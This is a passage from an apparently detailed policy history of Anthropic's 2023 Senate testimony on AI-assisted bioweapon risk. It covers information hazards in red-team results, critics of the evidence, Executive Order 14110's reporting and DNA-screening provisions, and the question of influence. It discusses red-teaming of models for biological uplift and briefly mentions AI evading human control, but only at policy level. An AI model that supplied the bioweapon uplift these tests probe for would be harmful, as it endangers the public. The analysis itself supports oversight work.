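Anthropic's other private channel was the disclosure process between companies, which Amodei had mentioned to Blumenthal. Anthropic said in its post that the process would cover both risks and ways to reduce them. The company also wanted new, impartial third parties to carry out national security evaluations, with proper protection for sensitive information. These evaluators could have read the full results and told the public whether they supported the forecast. Private briefings by companies were still common three years later. In August 2026 The Daily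 Beast, quoting the Washington Post, reported that OpenAI had recently held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies.

### The case for withholding

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the usual vocabulary for this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. One type he listed is the attention hazard. A would-be attacker has many possible methods to consider, and an expert warning that one is especially dangerous shortens the search, even if the method was never secret.

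The detailed results of a red-teaming study are an information hazard because they show which of the model's answers are correct. In 2023 a novice could not easily tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, but Casagrande's experts had marked them. An attacker could therefore have found the marked transcripts more useful than the model itself. This is a strong argument for keeping secret both the transcripts and any breakdown of which answers were correct.

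*Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (The Atlantic, 2004), by the journalist Alan Cullison, documents a case of an attention hazard involving these weapons. It describes messages on a computer that Cullison bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled. In a 1999 message, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when the enemy drew attention to them by repeatedly worrying aloud about how simple they were to produce. The general warning had caught his interest without any technical detail.

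That case supports secrecy less than it first appears to. Amodei withheld the details but gave the warning on the record, in front of reporters, and it is the warning that creates an attention hazard. He could reply that OpenAI's system card, the classroom exercise and the July bills had already made the idea public, so the testimony probably added little. If so, fear of drawing attention doesn't justify withholding the size of the question set.

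Congress had argued about dangerous information before. According to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), Senator Dianne Feinstein tried to make it illegal to publish bomb recipes on the internet after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Congress eventually passed a narrow ban, which did not seem to work very well. Feinstein was still on the Judiciary Committee in July 2023. Her experience suggests that information is easier to withhold than to control after release. An important difference is that bombs of this kind had already killed hundreds of people, whereas an attack with AI-assisted biological weapons was hypothetical.

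People who want the public to see concrete evidence also withhold some of it. Dance reported in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Esvelt shared several of his chatbot conversations with The New York Times but considered others too dangerous to share. Bengio told the subcommittee that some research on defending against dangerous AI should be classified and go only to trusted parties. He also said the organisations doing it should not be run for profit, which would rule out Anthropic.

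### The critics and the replies

When a company keeps its evidence private, others have to take its claims on trust. In November 2023 Semafor's reporter concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that LLMs would increase the risk of bioterrorism, especially compared with a search engine. She noted that AI researchers worried about bioterrorism rarely discussed the practical obstacles that biosecurity specialists raised with her. An anonymous blogger, 1a3orn, had checked the citations in a policy paper on LLMs and bioterrorism and found them unconvincing.

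The most substantial criticism came from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. She told Semafor that people tend to imagine new technologies developing in a straight line and forget "the challenges and the contingencies of the people using them". Her research showed that each stage of making a weapon needed different, highly trained experts. She said an AI model might replace some of their work, but not what they learn by working in a laboratory. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security added that an attacker could not predict how a pathogen would behave once it was among people. Virologists cannot reliably predict this even for new strains of the virus that causes COVID-19.

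These critics doubted that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge that can be written down, and no success rate on written questions could prove them wrong. Anthropic could have partly answered them by publishing its assumptions. According to its post, the project began by defining which information is dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate it would have to be. Without seeing those definitions, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could not tell whether the study had taken laboratory skill into account.

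In reply, Casagrande told Semafor that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science and were improving extremely fast. His opinion carries some weight because he came from biosecurity rather than the AI industry, although AI developers were paying his firm. Anthropic declined to comment further on the findings.

Critics also pointed to the company's commercial interests. Anthropic suspected that once someone released a capable enough open-weight model, bad actors could extract dangerous biological abilities from smaller models adapted from it. This part of its argument could do the most damage to rivals that publish their weights, but Anthropic reported no tests of open-weight models. Semafor observed that people had repeatedly cited the biological threat as a reason for caution about open models.

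In Anthropic's defence, Amodei had not asked for a ban on open models, and the testing rules he wanted would also have applied to his own company. Some suspicion remains, because mandatory testing burdens a company least if it already does the testing.

The accusation returned in harsher form in October 2025. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, 2025). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state legislation that he thought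 was harming start-ups.

Amodei replied a week later. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025), he rejected "inaccurate claims" about the company's positions and stressed its agreement with the administration on key areas of AI policy. He also listed Anthropic's work for the government, including a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War. The dispute concerned state laws and the company's motives, and neither man's argument settles whether the biological findings of 2023 were right. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check such findings, but outsiders had no means of doing so in 2023.

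### Five levels of detail

Anthropic could have disclosed several levels of detail between a bare conclusion and a full transcript. The table lists five levels, from least to most hazardous.

| Level | Hazard if public | What it helps a legislator decide | Public by 26 July 2023? | Could it safely have been? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Some attention hazard | Whether to take up the subject | Yes | Yes |
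| Method: testers, number of questions, repeats, grading | Hardly any more | How much to trust the conclusion, and what tests to require of other companies | In part | Yes |
| Aggregate numbers: overall success rates, change between models, effect of safeguards | Low, if not broken down by step | How urgent the problem is, and whether safeguards work | No | Yes, as totals |
| Examples of answers | Moderate to high, depending on the choice | Little without expert advice | No | Only harmless substitutes |
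| Full transcripts | Highest | Almost nothing more, though independent experts could regrade them | No | No |

The hazard rises with each level of detail, but the method and the aggregate numbers are the most useful to a legislator. Anthropic published part of the method and none of the numbers. The White House officials who met Casagrande saw a physical example, which is vivid but weak evidence of how often a model is right.

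A simple calculation shows why an aggregate success rate would have been useful. Anthropic wrote that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. Suppose a task has ten steps, the user needs a correct answer at each one, and the model's errors are independent. A model that is right half the time at each step gets all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent per step it succeeds in about 35 per cent of attempts, and at 99 per cent in about 90 per cent. Amodei's phrase "incompletely and unreliably" fits both the 50 per cent model and the 90 per cent model, though only the first is nearly useless for the whole task. The senators could not tell which he was describing. Real steps are not independent, and users can consult other sources, so the calculation shows only why the rate matters.

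Later disclosures suggest that the second and third levels were safe enough to publish. In a public statement to the Senate, Casagrande described the size of the question set, the number of repeats and the direction of change, but not the exact rates. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gave more detail, including the time participants had, the comparison group with internet access only, the use of expert graders, the scores of each group, and a laboratory pilot with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. An attacker could not use any of this to work out which answers to trust. Anthropic had not yet run those trials in July 2023, but it could have published equivalent facts about the study it had at the time.

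The remaining levels require someone who can see secret material and speak about it in public. Hersman and Nelson argue that companies and governments can't do this work separately, because companies lack classified intelligence about attackers, and governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users and knowledge of their own models. They propose partnerships whose staff have clearance to see both kinds of information.

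Outside confirmation could also have made up for some of the missing detail. A company that found a weakness in the encryption protecting online banking, for example, could show its method to a government cybersecurity agency. The agency could then announce that the weakness was real without explaining how it worked, and the public would not have to rely on the company's word. In 2023 Amodei could cite only the unease of officials he did not name. A biological finding is harder to confirm, however. Mathematicians can check a weakness in an algorithm from a written argument, but an agency checking Anthropic's study would have needed the model, the questions and its own biologists.

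## Biosecurity provisions of Executive Order 14110 and how they were carried out

On 30 October 2023, three months after the hearing, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order also covered jobs, privacy and civil rights, but its safety section repeatedly addressed biological weapons. Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, told agencies to study how AI might help someone make such weapons, and tied federal research money to DNA screening.

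### What a president can order without Congress

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to the agencies he runs. It lets him act without waiting for Congress to pass a law (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*). According to the service's *Executive Orders*, an order has the force of law only if it rests on power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated to him. He cannot use one to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and the next president can revoke it, as President Trump did with Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

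Congress had not given Biden a general power to license AI models or to make every DNA seller screen its orders, so he used two powers he already had. He required AI companies to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. He promoted screening by using the government's role as a major funder of biological research. The other biological provisions were instructions to agencies to test, study or write guidance.

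The table lists the main tasks, with the order's deadlines converted from numbers of days to dates. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and OSTP is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

| Task | Responsible body | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers of the most powerful models report to the government | Department of Commerce | 28 January 2024 | Duty in force by 29 January 2024; proposed rule on quarterly reports, September 2024 |
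| Write red-teaming guidelines and start work on tests for dangerous abilities, including in biology | NIST | 26 July 2024 | Risk frameworks for generative AI and dual-use foundation models |
| Plan and develop tools to evaluate biological, chemical, nuclear and other threats from AI | Department of Energy | 26 July 2024 | Expanded test facilities, already in use for nuclear risk by October 2024 |
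| Commission a study of AI and biosecurity | Department of Defense | 27 February 2024 | National Academies committee at work from June 2024; study published in March 2025 |
| Report to the president on AI and CBRN threats | Department of Homeland Security | 27 April 2024 | Delivered in April 2024, public in June |
| Write a framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening | OSTP | 27 April 2024 | Released on 29 April 2024, revised in September |
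| Start work on technical standards for screening | NIST | 27 April 2024 | Under way with a research consortium by June 2024 |
| Make screening a condition of research funding | Agencies that fund the life sciences | 26 October 2024 | Condition due to apply from 26 April 2025 |
| Develop a framework for stress-testing screening | Department of Homeland Security | 26 October 2024 | Initial framework of principles by 30 October 2024 |

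The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published on the order's first anniversary, reported that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than 100 actions due that year. The known dates for the biological tasks broadly support this. But a completed action could be anything from a binding duty on companies to a first set of principles, so the total is a poor guide to how much protection the order provided.

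### Which models the order covered

Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples are "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

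The order's wording about non-experts is close to Amodei's forecast, whether or not his testimony influenced it. Unlike his written forecast, the definition did not depend on whether adequate safeguards were in place. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous abilities, such as training it to refuse. This makes sense in a security rule because safeguards can fail. The order also required the Commerce Department to consult the public on open-weight models and report to the president within 270 days, which the department did. The order imposed no restrictions on those models.

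The definition was hard to apply because nobody had yet measured well whether a model "substantially" lowers the barrier. Biden therefore used computing power as a temporary substitute. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general threshold and 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

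In a post on the order's DNA provisions, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the lower threshold put biological models under more oversight than general ones. Biological models work with sequences such as DNA rather than with prose, and their likely users already know some biology. Chatbots came under the general threshold. The lower threshold therefore fits Matheny's warning about AI-designed pathogens better than Amodei's forecast about amateurs.

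Both thresholds measure the computation used to train a model rather than its capabilities. Amodei had told the senators that the efficiency of training algorithms was doubling about every year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2023 would take only a quarter as many in 2025, and the developer would not have to report the new model. Biden's order addressed this by having Commerce update the conditions regularly. A fixed number did let companies work out before training whether they had to report.

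### Reports without a pass mark

A company developing a model above the threshold had to tell the government about its training activities and plans, who held the model's weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from theft. It also had to report the model's results in red teaming that followed NIST's guidance, and what it had done to reduce the risks. Until NIST wrote that guidance, the company had to report the results of "any red-team testing" it had done on whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

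In July 2023, Anthropic chose which officials to brief and what to tell them. Under the order, a company with similar findings about a large enough model had to report them to the Commerce Department. But the provision did not require Commerce to publish anything, so the public and most of Congress still depended on what companies chose to disclose.

The reporting duty took effect. In January 2024, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies, especially of safety test results. By the end of October, companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. Neither the January announcement nor the later one gave the number of companies or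 any findings.

Commerce then tried to make the reporting regular. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, published on 11 September 2024, the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed adding the duty to its existing rules on industry surveys. Companies would have had to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The rule was still only a proposal when the administration reviewed the order's first year.

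Amodei had asked for tests that models would have to pass, but the reporting duty did not require a model to pass any test before release. A company could report that its model gave dangerous help with biology and release it anyway without breaching the duty. The interim wording on biology covered only tests that the company had already done, so a company that tested little had little to report.

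There were reasons to require only reporting. Amodei had warned that without good measurement a regulatory system would be a rubber stamp, and in 2023 nobody had a biological test reliable enough to decide whether a company could sell a product. Blocking releases would probably also have required a new law. Through compulsory reports, officials could at least learn what the companies were finding while NIST worked on better tests. But the order gave Commerce no procedure for stopping a model if a report revealed something alarming.

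### Government testing

The order's main provisions on biology do not mention the US AI Safety Institute, which came to lead federal testing. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute, part of the Commerce Department, while visiting Britain for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. By October 2024 it had begun testing major new models before release, under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. This testing was closer to Amodei's request for outside testers than the order's reporting requirement was, but the companies took part voluntarily and the institute could not stop a release.

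Biden gave the institute work on biology in a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, which the executive order had required his staff to prepare. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) summarises the relevant tasks. The institute was to seek voluntary early testing of at least two frontier models, including tests of their capacity to speed up the development of biological weapons. It was also to issue guidance on measuring that capacity and checking whether safeguards work, and to plan classified evaluations with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The Department of Energy was to set up a pilot project equipped to run classified tests.

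Classified testing could have provided the independent check that Anthropic's private briefings lacked. But the memorandum came less than three months before Biden left office. That same month, the institute issued a request for information on AI models for chemistry and biology, still asking researchers and companies basic questions about how people should develop and use these models.

### The Homeland Security report

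Biden asked the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and how AI might help to counter them. He also asked which types of AI model posed the risk and how the government should regulate or oversee those models. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report, which was 24 pages long according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

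Like Amodei, the office thought AI could increase the risk, but it gave no date. It wrote that the spread and growing abilities of AI tools "may lead to significant changes in the landscape of threats" over time, as quoted in Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). It thought publicly available tools could make it easier for malicious actors to find information about chemical and biological weapons. It added that weaknesses in existing biological and chemical security rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make deliberate and accidental harm more likely.

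The office still regarded access to a laboratory as an obstacle for attackers, though it worried that laboratories run remotely for paying customers might weaken that barrier. It also found that some current chemical and biological models suffered from high failure rates, invented answers and doubtful data, as reported in Axios' *DHS* (2024), but it expected further development to make them more accurate. This broadly matches Amodei's description to the senators in July 2023 of unreliable but improving tools. The press accounts of the report include no measurements of uplift, so it counts as an informed official judgement rather than a test of his forecast.

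The recommendations mostly concerned guidance and coordination. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the office wanted criteria for keeping sensitive biological and chemical data out of public databases that developers could use to train AI. It proposed standard questions for testing LLMs, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", and a common framework for outside testers to evaluate models before release. It also recommended training in CBRN threats for evaluators who had passed background checks or held security clearances.

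None of this was legally binding. The office noted that the country had no overarching legal framework for overseeing AI research and development. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told FedScoop that the leading developers all wanted to do a good job on these risks but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". If she was right, common standards and expert testers would have helped even without a law, at least with cooperative companies.

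### The 2024 screening framework

The order's most concrete biological measure concerned DNA sellers rather than AI companies. Biden justified it on the grounds that AI could substantially increase the misuse of synthetic nucleic acids. OSTP (2024) released the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 29 April 2024, building on voluntary guidance that HHS had finished the previous October. The framework would require researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, only from companies that followed it.

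According to *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a company first had to attest that it followed the framework. Someone authorized to speak for the company signed a statement, which the company posted on a public website or gave to the federally funded customer and the funding agency. The company had to renew the statement by 1 January each year and, if it stopped following the framework, tell those customers and agencies within 72 hours.

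DNA sellers then had to check each customer's order for sequences "of concern". The framework defined these as sequences whose best match was to a federally controlled agent or toxin, unless the identical sequence also occurred in something unregulated. Sellers had to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. From 13 October 2026 they were to check every stretch of 50, consider a customer's orders together, and cover dangerous sequences from agents outside the federal lists. Makers of benchtop synthesizers were to build comparable checks into their machines by the same date.

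Sellers also had to identify every customer. If an order contained a sequence of concern, the seller had to verify that the customer and their institution had a legitimate use for it, and ask whether anyone else would receive the material. Sellers were to report suspicious orders to the FBI, or to Commerce if they suspected a breach of export law. They had to keep their screening records for at least three years, including the reasons for approving any flagged order, and protect their data from intruders.

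The framework relied on companies to vouch for their own compliance. On a draft attestation form from the CDC, the federal public health agency, the signatory declared that the company followed the framework "to the best of my knowledge". The form would have taken an estimated 20 minutes to complete, and nobody had to inspect the company's system first. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued that self-attestation had "permitted dangerous gaps" and called for outside audits that would test sellers with difficult sequences and customers.

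Self-attestation let OSTP start without first building an inspection service, and OSTP left room for audits later. Self-attestation also gave the government a signed promise to which it could hold a company. But it works least well when a seller is careless or mistaken, because a seller that sincerely believes its screening works can sign the form even if the screening doesn't work.

The other weakness was the framework's reliance on federal funding. CSET pointed out that a condition on research grants covers most biological research but not a lone attacker who has no grant. This is a serious limitation for the threat Amodei described, since the amateurs in his forecast would not be applying for federal grants. The framework did reach some private buyers, because sellers that attested to following it had to screen those orders as well, and OSTP expected other research funders to adopt the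 requirement. But sellers that didn't need federally funded customers could ignore the framework, and CSET concluded that covering everyone would take legislation.

The condition did not take effect under Biden, even for grant holders. The order gave funding agencies 180 days from the framework's release, but in September 2024 OSTP added a grace period until April 2025 (26 April, according to the Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions*). Trump revoked the order three months before that date, and the White House did not issue a new national screening policy until November 2026, after the stricter checks were due to start.

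### Standards and stress tests

Two further tasks were meant to make up for the lack of verification. NIST was to develop technical standards with industry, including ways to assess whether a seller's screening met them. It worked with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a group of researchers and companies that published *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* in February 2025.

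Experts at a CSET webinar in June 2024 explained why the standards would be difficult. Whether a sequence is dangerous depends on its context, and a list of such sequences needs constant updating. Deciding which customers have a legitimate use is no easier. Sarah Carter, a panellist, said there were "very few resources about how those decisions should be made". The framework called for companies to make this judgement, so without common standards two honest sellers could reach opposite decisions about the same customer.

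The order also required the Department of Homeland Security to develop a way to stress-test sellers' screening and report the results to the White House every year. These tests could have shown whether the companies' promises were true. The department met its deadline by producing an initial framework by the end of October 2024, with principles for evaluating how well screening worked, but those principles could not show whether any particular seller would have caught a dangerous order.

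### The National Academies study

Biden gave the Department of Defense 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies but set no deadline for finishing it. The committee held public meetings from August to October 2024. It published its report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025, when the executive order was no longer in force.

The committee assessed the uplift from specialised design software trained on biological data, meaning how much it adds to what people could already do. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), the Academies' news release, groups the findings by three possible harmful uses. Existing tools could design toxins, but the resulting threat would probably be local rather than an epidemic. They might model some features linked to how harmful an existing pathogen is, though scarce data and the complexity of biology limited them.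 No available tool could design a completely new virus, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

The committee also found that these tools do not necessarily make it easier to physically make what they design, a step it considered a major barrier. For that reason, it saw DNA screening as an important checkpoint and wanted more research on better screening methods, including ones that use AI. The finding only partly supports the critics who had stressed laboratory work in 2023, because it concerns tools that produce designs, while the fear about chatbots was that they might also coach someone through the laboratory work.

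The committee did not examine that possibility. It excluded general chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, from its study, except for their future use as assistants for operating biological tools. Biden's instruction had been broader, covering the ways AI can increase biosecurity risks, "including" those from models trained on biological data. The fullest scientific assessment to come out of the order therefore neither confirmed nor refuted Amodei's forecast. The committee also worked without classified information and did not intend its report as a threat assessment.

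The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, under which officials decide in advance what evidence should prompt them to act. If researchers assemble a certain kind of dataset, officials should watch for the ability it might give AI models. If that ability appears, they should assess the danger and respond. The committee thought data would give the earliest warning, because a biological model cannot learn what nobody has measured. The strategy avoids regulating based on predictions but requires continued monitoring, which the committee recommended that the Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute carry out.

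## How far the testimony shaped the executive order

The sequence of events alone is weak evidence that Amodei's testimony influenced Executive Order 14110. President Biden signed the order ninety-seven days after Amodei testified, and people naturally connect the two because its definition of a dangerous model resembles Amodei's forecast. Analysts at Harvard's Belfer Center quoted the forecast, then a call by OpenAI's Sam Altman to regulate models "that could help create novel biological agents", then the order's biosecurity tasks, but they did not claim that Amodei had influenced Biden. By the summer of 2023 several people were telling the White House much the same thing as Amodei, so the order might have looked the same if he had never testified.

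A change to the draft order after Amodei testified on 25 July would be better evidence of influence, as would a provision that only he had proposed or a drafter who credited him. A claim of influence is documented if a participant or an official record confirms it, plausible if it fits the known facts but nobody has confirmed it, and unsupported if it rests on timing alone or contradicts the evidence.

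### What was under way before the hearing

The White House had started work months before the testimony. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024), published in Wired, begins the story in March 2023, when Prabhakar, the director of OSTP, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden what AI could do. Levy attributed the order to the shock of ChatGPT, which had made it obvious that the government needed to regulate faster.

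Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave a similar chronology, which did not include the hearing, in a podcast interview with Haddad (2024). Biden and Harris brought the companies' chief executives to the White House in May 2023 to talk about voluntary commitments. The companies came back with commitments in July, and "we built on that", Buchanan said, with the order in October.

The White House's work on AI already covered biological risks before Amodei testified. Casagrande had shown White House officials his black box in the spring, and the commitments of 21 July put biological, chemical and radiological risks first among the dangers companies should test for. The White House announced the same day that it was developing an executive order.

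Even the wording in the executive order that sounds most like Amodei's testimony had already appeared in a government document. The July commitments refer to ways that AI could "lower barriers to entry" for developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons. The order, issued three months later, treats a model as dangerous if it could end up "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to do nearly the same things. Amodei had instead spoken of widening the range of actors.

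The word "non-experts" is new in the order, and the drafters could have taken the idea from several sources. Amodei stressed expertise more than anyone else at the hearing, but in March OpenAI had described GPT-4 explaining hard-to-find information to non-experts, and on 18 July Markey's office had warned about people "with limited technical knowledge".

The testimony did not start the work on the order or introduce biological weapons into it. It could still have changed the draft, because the drafters had fourteen weeks left before Biden signed the order. The July draft is not public, so outsiders cannot compare it with the signed text.

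### The recommendations and the order

Amodei's written statement breaks his three broad recommendations into smaller requests, each of which can be compared with the order.

| What Amodei asked for | Nearest provision in the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips and chip-making equipment from bad actors | No direct counterpart in the safety section; Commerce to propose that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Weak |
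| Strict cybersecurity standards for stored models | Developers report how they protect model weights | Partial |
| Safety tests that models must pass, during training and before release | Developers report red-team results, with no pass mark | Partial |
| Top priority for national security risks such as biology | Biology named in the testing guidance, the reporting duty and the task for Homeland Security | Close |
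| Tests for systems that could escape control | Evading human oversight is part of the definition; reports cover self-replication | Close |
| Government and third parties to lead red teaming on national security | Energy Department develops tests and may consult outside evaluators | Close |
| NIST to oversee measurement, with more funding | NIST writes the guidelines, with no new money | Close, except on funding |
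| A National AI Research Resource | National Science Foundation to launch a pilot | Close |

Most of Amodei's requests have some counterpart in the order, but a match is weaker evidence of his influence the more likely the provision was to appear anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that drafters who had never heard of him would have given NIST this job 90% of the time, and drafters following his advice would always have done so. Finding NIST in the order would then multiply the odds that he influenced it by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The 90% figure may even be too low, since NIST already had its AI Risk Management Framework and Biden told it to write a companion to that framework.

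The other close matches were not distinctive to Amodei's testimony either. He described the research resource as a proposal that Anthropic supported, and his statement links to a joint letter of 19 July 2023 in its favour. The companies had already promised to test for biological risks and self-replication. Blumenthal had listed independent third-party testing among his own ideas before any witness spoke. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he also told the hearing that the White House's principles matched much of what senators had said, notably at their previous hearing. If Congress influenced the White House on testing, it may have done so before Amodei appeared.

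One phrase in the order does recall the testimony. Biden told the Energy Department to build tests that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems can do. Amodei had twice told the senators that his forecast was a "straightforward extrapolation", and had urged them to set policy for the technology of two or three years ahead. This is the best textual clue in the order that the testimony influenced it, but people who work on AI often use the word "extrapolation", and a RAND analyst or an Energy Department scientist could easily have supplied it.

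His most distinctive request was to require models to pass tests before release, and Biden did not adopt it. This is only weak evidence that the drafters ignored him, since they may have liked the idea but lacked the power to impose it. Buchanan told Haddad that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop". When she asked about forcing companies to disclose their training data, he said that what the government could compel was ultimately up to Congress.

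The order also included several measures that Amodei had not asked for. It required developers and others to report large computing clusters to the government, a measure similar to one Matheny had suggested in March 2023. It directed agencies to review their own data for material that could help someone develop CBRN weapons, including by training AI systems on it. It also made DNA screening a condition of federal research funding.

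### Where the DNA screening came from

Screening is the hardest provision to credit to the testimony, because Amodei did not ask for it.

CSET noted that biosecurity experts, including the government's own National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, had for decades recommended mandatory screening of gene synthesis sequences and customers. A week before the hearing, Markey's Securing Gene Synthesis Act had also proposed using federal purchasing to promote screening, as Biden's executive order did in October. Markey wanted HHS to verify compliance, but the order accepted self-attestation.

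Hopkins (2026) also points to causes other than the hearing in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, a history of screening from voluntary industry practice to executive and legislative action. She attributes screening's political momentum to shared national security concerns in both parties, industry support for binding requirements, and biosecurity incidents. Amodei added to the bipartisan concern, at least indirectly, but senators from both parties were already sponsoring bills on gene synthesis when he testified.

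The idea of a funding condition on screening may plausibly have reached the order through either of two advocacy groups, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Both had endorsed Markey and Budd's bill on AI and biosecurity in July 2023. The Johns Hopkins center has since said that such a condition was one of its main recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025. That confirms that it later lobbied for the policy, but not that it advised Biden's drafters in 2023.

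Casagrande's briefing, which came from Anthropic's side, is another possible influence on the order. The DNA in his box came from commercial suppliers, so the officials saw the gap that screening is supposed to close. If the briefing helped put screening into the order, Anthropic influenced the order's main biological measure through its research rather than its chief executive's testimony. Bloomberg Law's account confirms that Casagrande gave the briefing, but there is no confirmation that the drafters acted on it.

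### What officials have said

Several people who worked for Biden have explained why the administration worried about AI or about biological weapons. Buchanan recalled Biden saying at the signing that he had seen a deepfake (a realistic fake video) of himself and could not tell that it was fake. In Buchanan's paraphrase, Biden called this "a catalyzing thing". Like Levy's story about the laptop, this suggests that seeing the technology at work impressed Biden more than forecasts did. But Biden's motive for wanting an order explains little about its biological clauses, which his staff and the agencies had to write.

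In *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI* (August 2026), Goldsmith asked Sherwood-Randall, Biden's homeland security adviser, how officials had thought about biological threats before ChatGPT. She cited the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which emerged around 2014, and admitted that she and her colleagues "didn't do a great job" of working out what to do about it. When ChatGPT arrived in 2022, they saw the risks accelerate. By her account, senior officials had faced an unsolved biosecurity problem for years before any AI company's chief executive raised it.

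Buchanan returned to the subject in June 2026, when he was advising Anthropic. AlterNet reported that he told CBS News the "long section on bio" in the order was proof that the Biden administration had been alert to the danger. He presented this as the administration's own foresight and did not mention the warning from Anthropic's chief executive, although an adviser to the company might have been expected to. Officials seldom volunteer that they acted on a company's advice, so the omission is weak evidence that the testimony had no influence.

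Vice President Kamala Harris came closest to repeating the testimony in public. Two days after Biden signed the order, she warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". Semafor reported her remark alongside Amodei's testimony but added that Amodei had echoed concerns from OpenAI, RAND and an Oxford researcher. "AI-formulated" also suggests a weapon that AI devised, which is closer to Matheny's warning about new pathogens than to Amodei's warning about amateurs.

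### RAND's part in the drafting

RAND's influence is much better documented. Politico reported in December 2023 that a senior information scientist at RAND and several colleagues had given the White House substantial written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which covers safety and biological weapons. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out these findings in a letter to Matheny in September 2024. According to Cruz, Matheny had openly acknowledged that RAND helped with the drafting, and a RAND spokesperson later described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

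Cruz opposed the order and argued that it was a plan to control what Americans can see and say, which is hard to reconcile with its biological provisions. But he and RAND agreed that RAND had supplied material for the order and disagreed only about how much.

He also claimed that the order contained all six policy recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who directed a technology and security centre at RAND, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. These seem to match the order much better than Amodei's. But Alstott testified less than six weeks before the signing, when RAND was either helping with the draft or had already done so, and he may have been recommending measures that he knew were in it. The match therefore confirms that RAND and the White House had similar ideas, but doesn't show who had them first.

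Matheny's March testimony, in which he suggested tracking computing hardware, is clearer evidence of influence on the order because he gave it before the May meeting with the chief executives. In his written statement, Amodei refers the senators to that testimony for "some similar concerns". RAND had already addressed AI and biological weapons publicly, and it helped draft the order.

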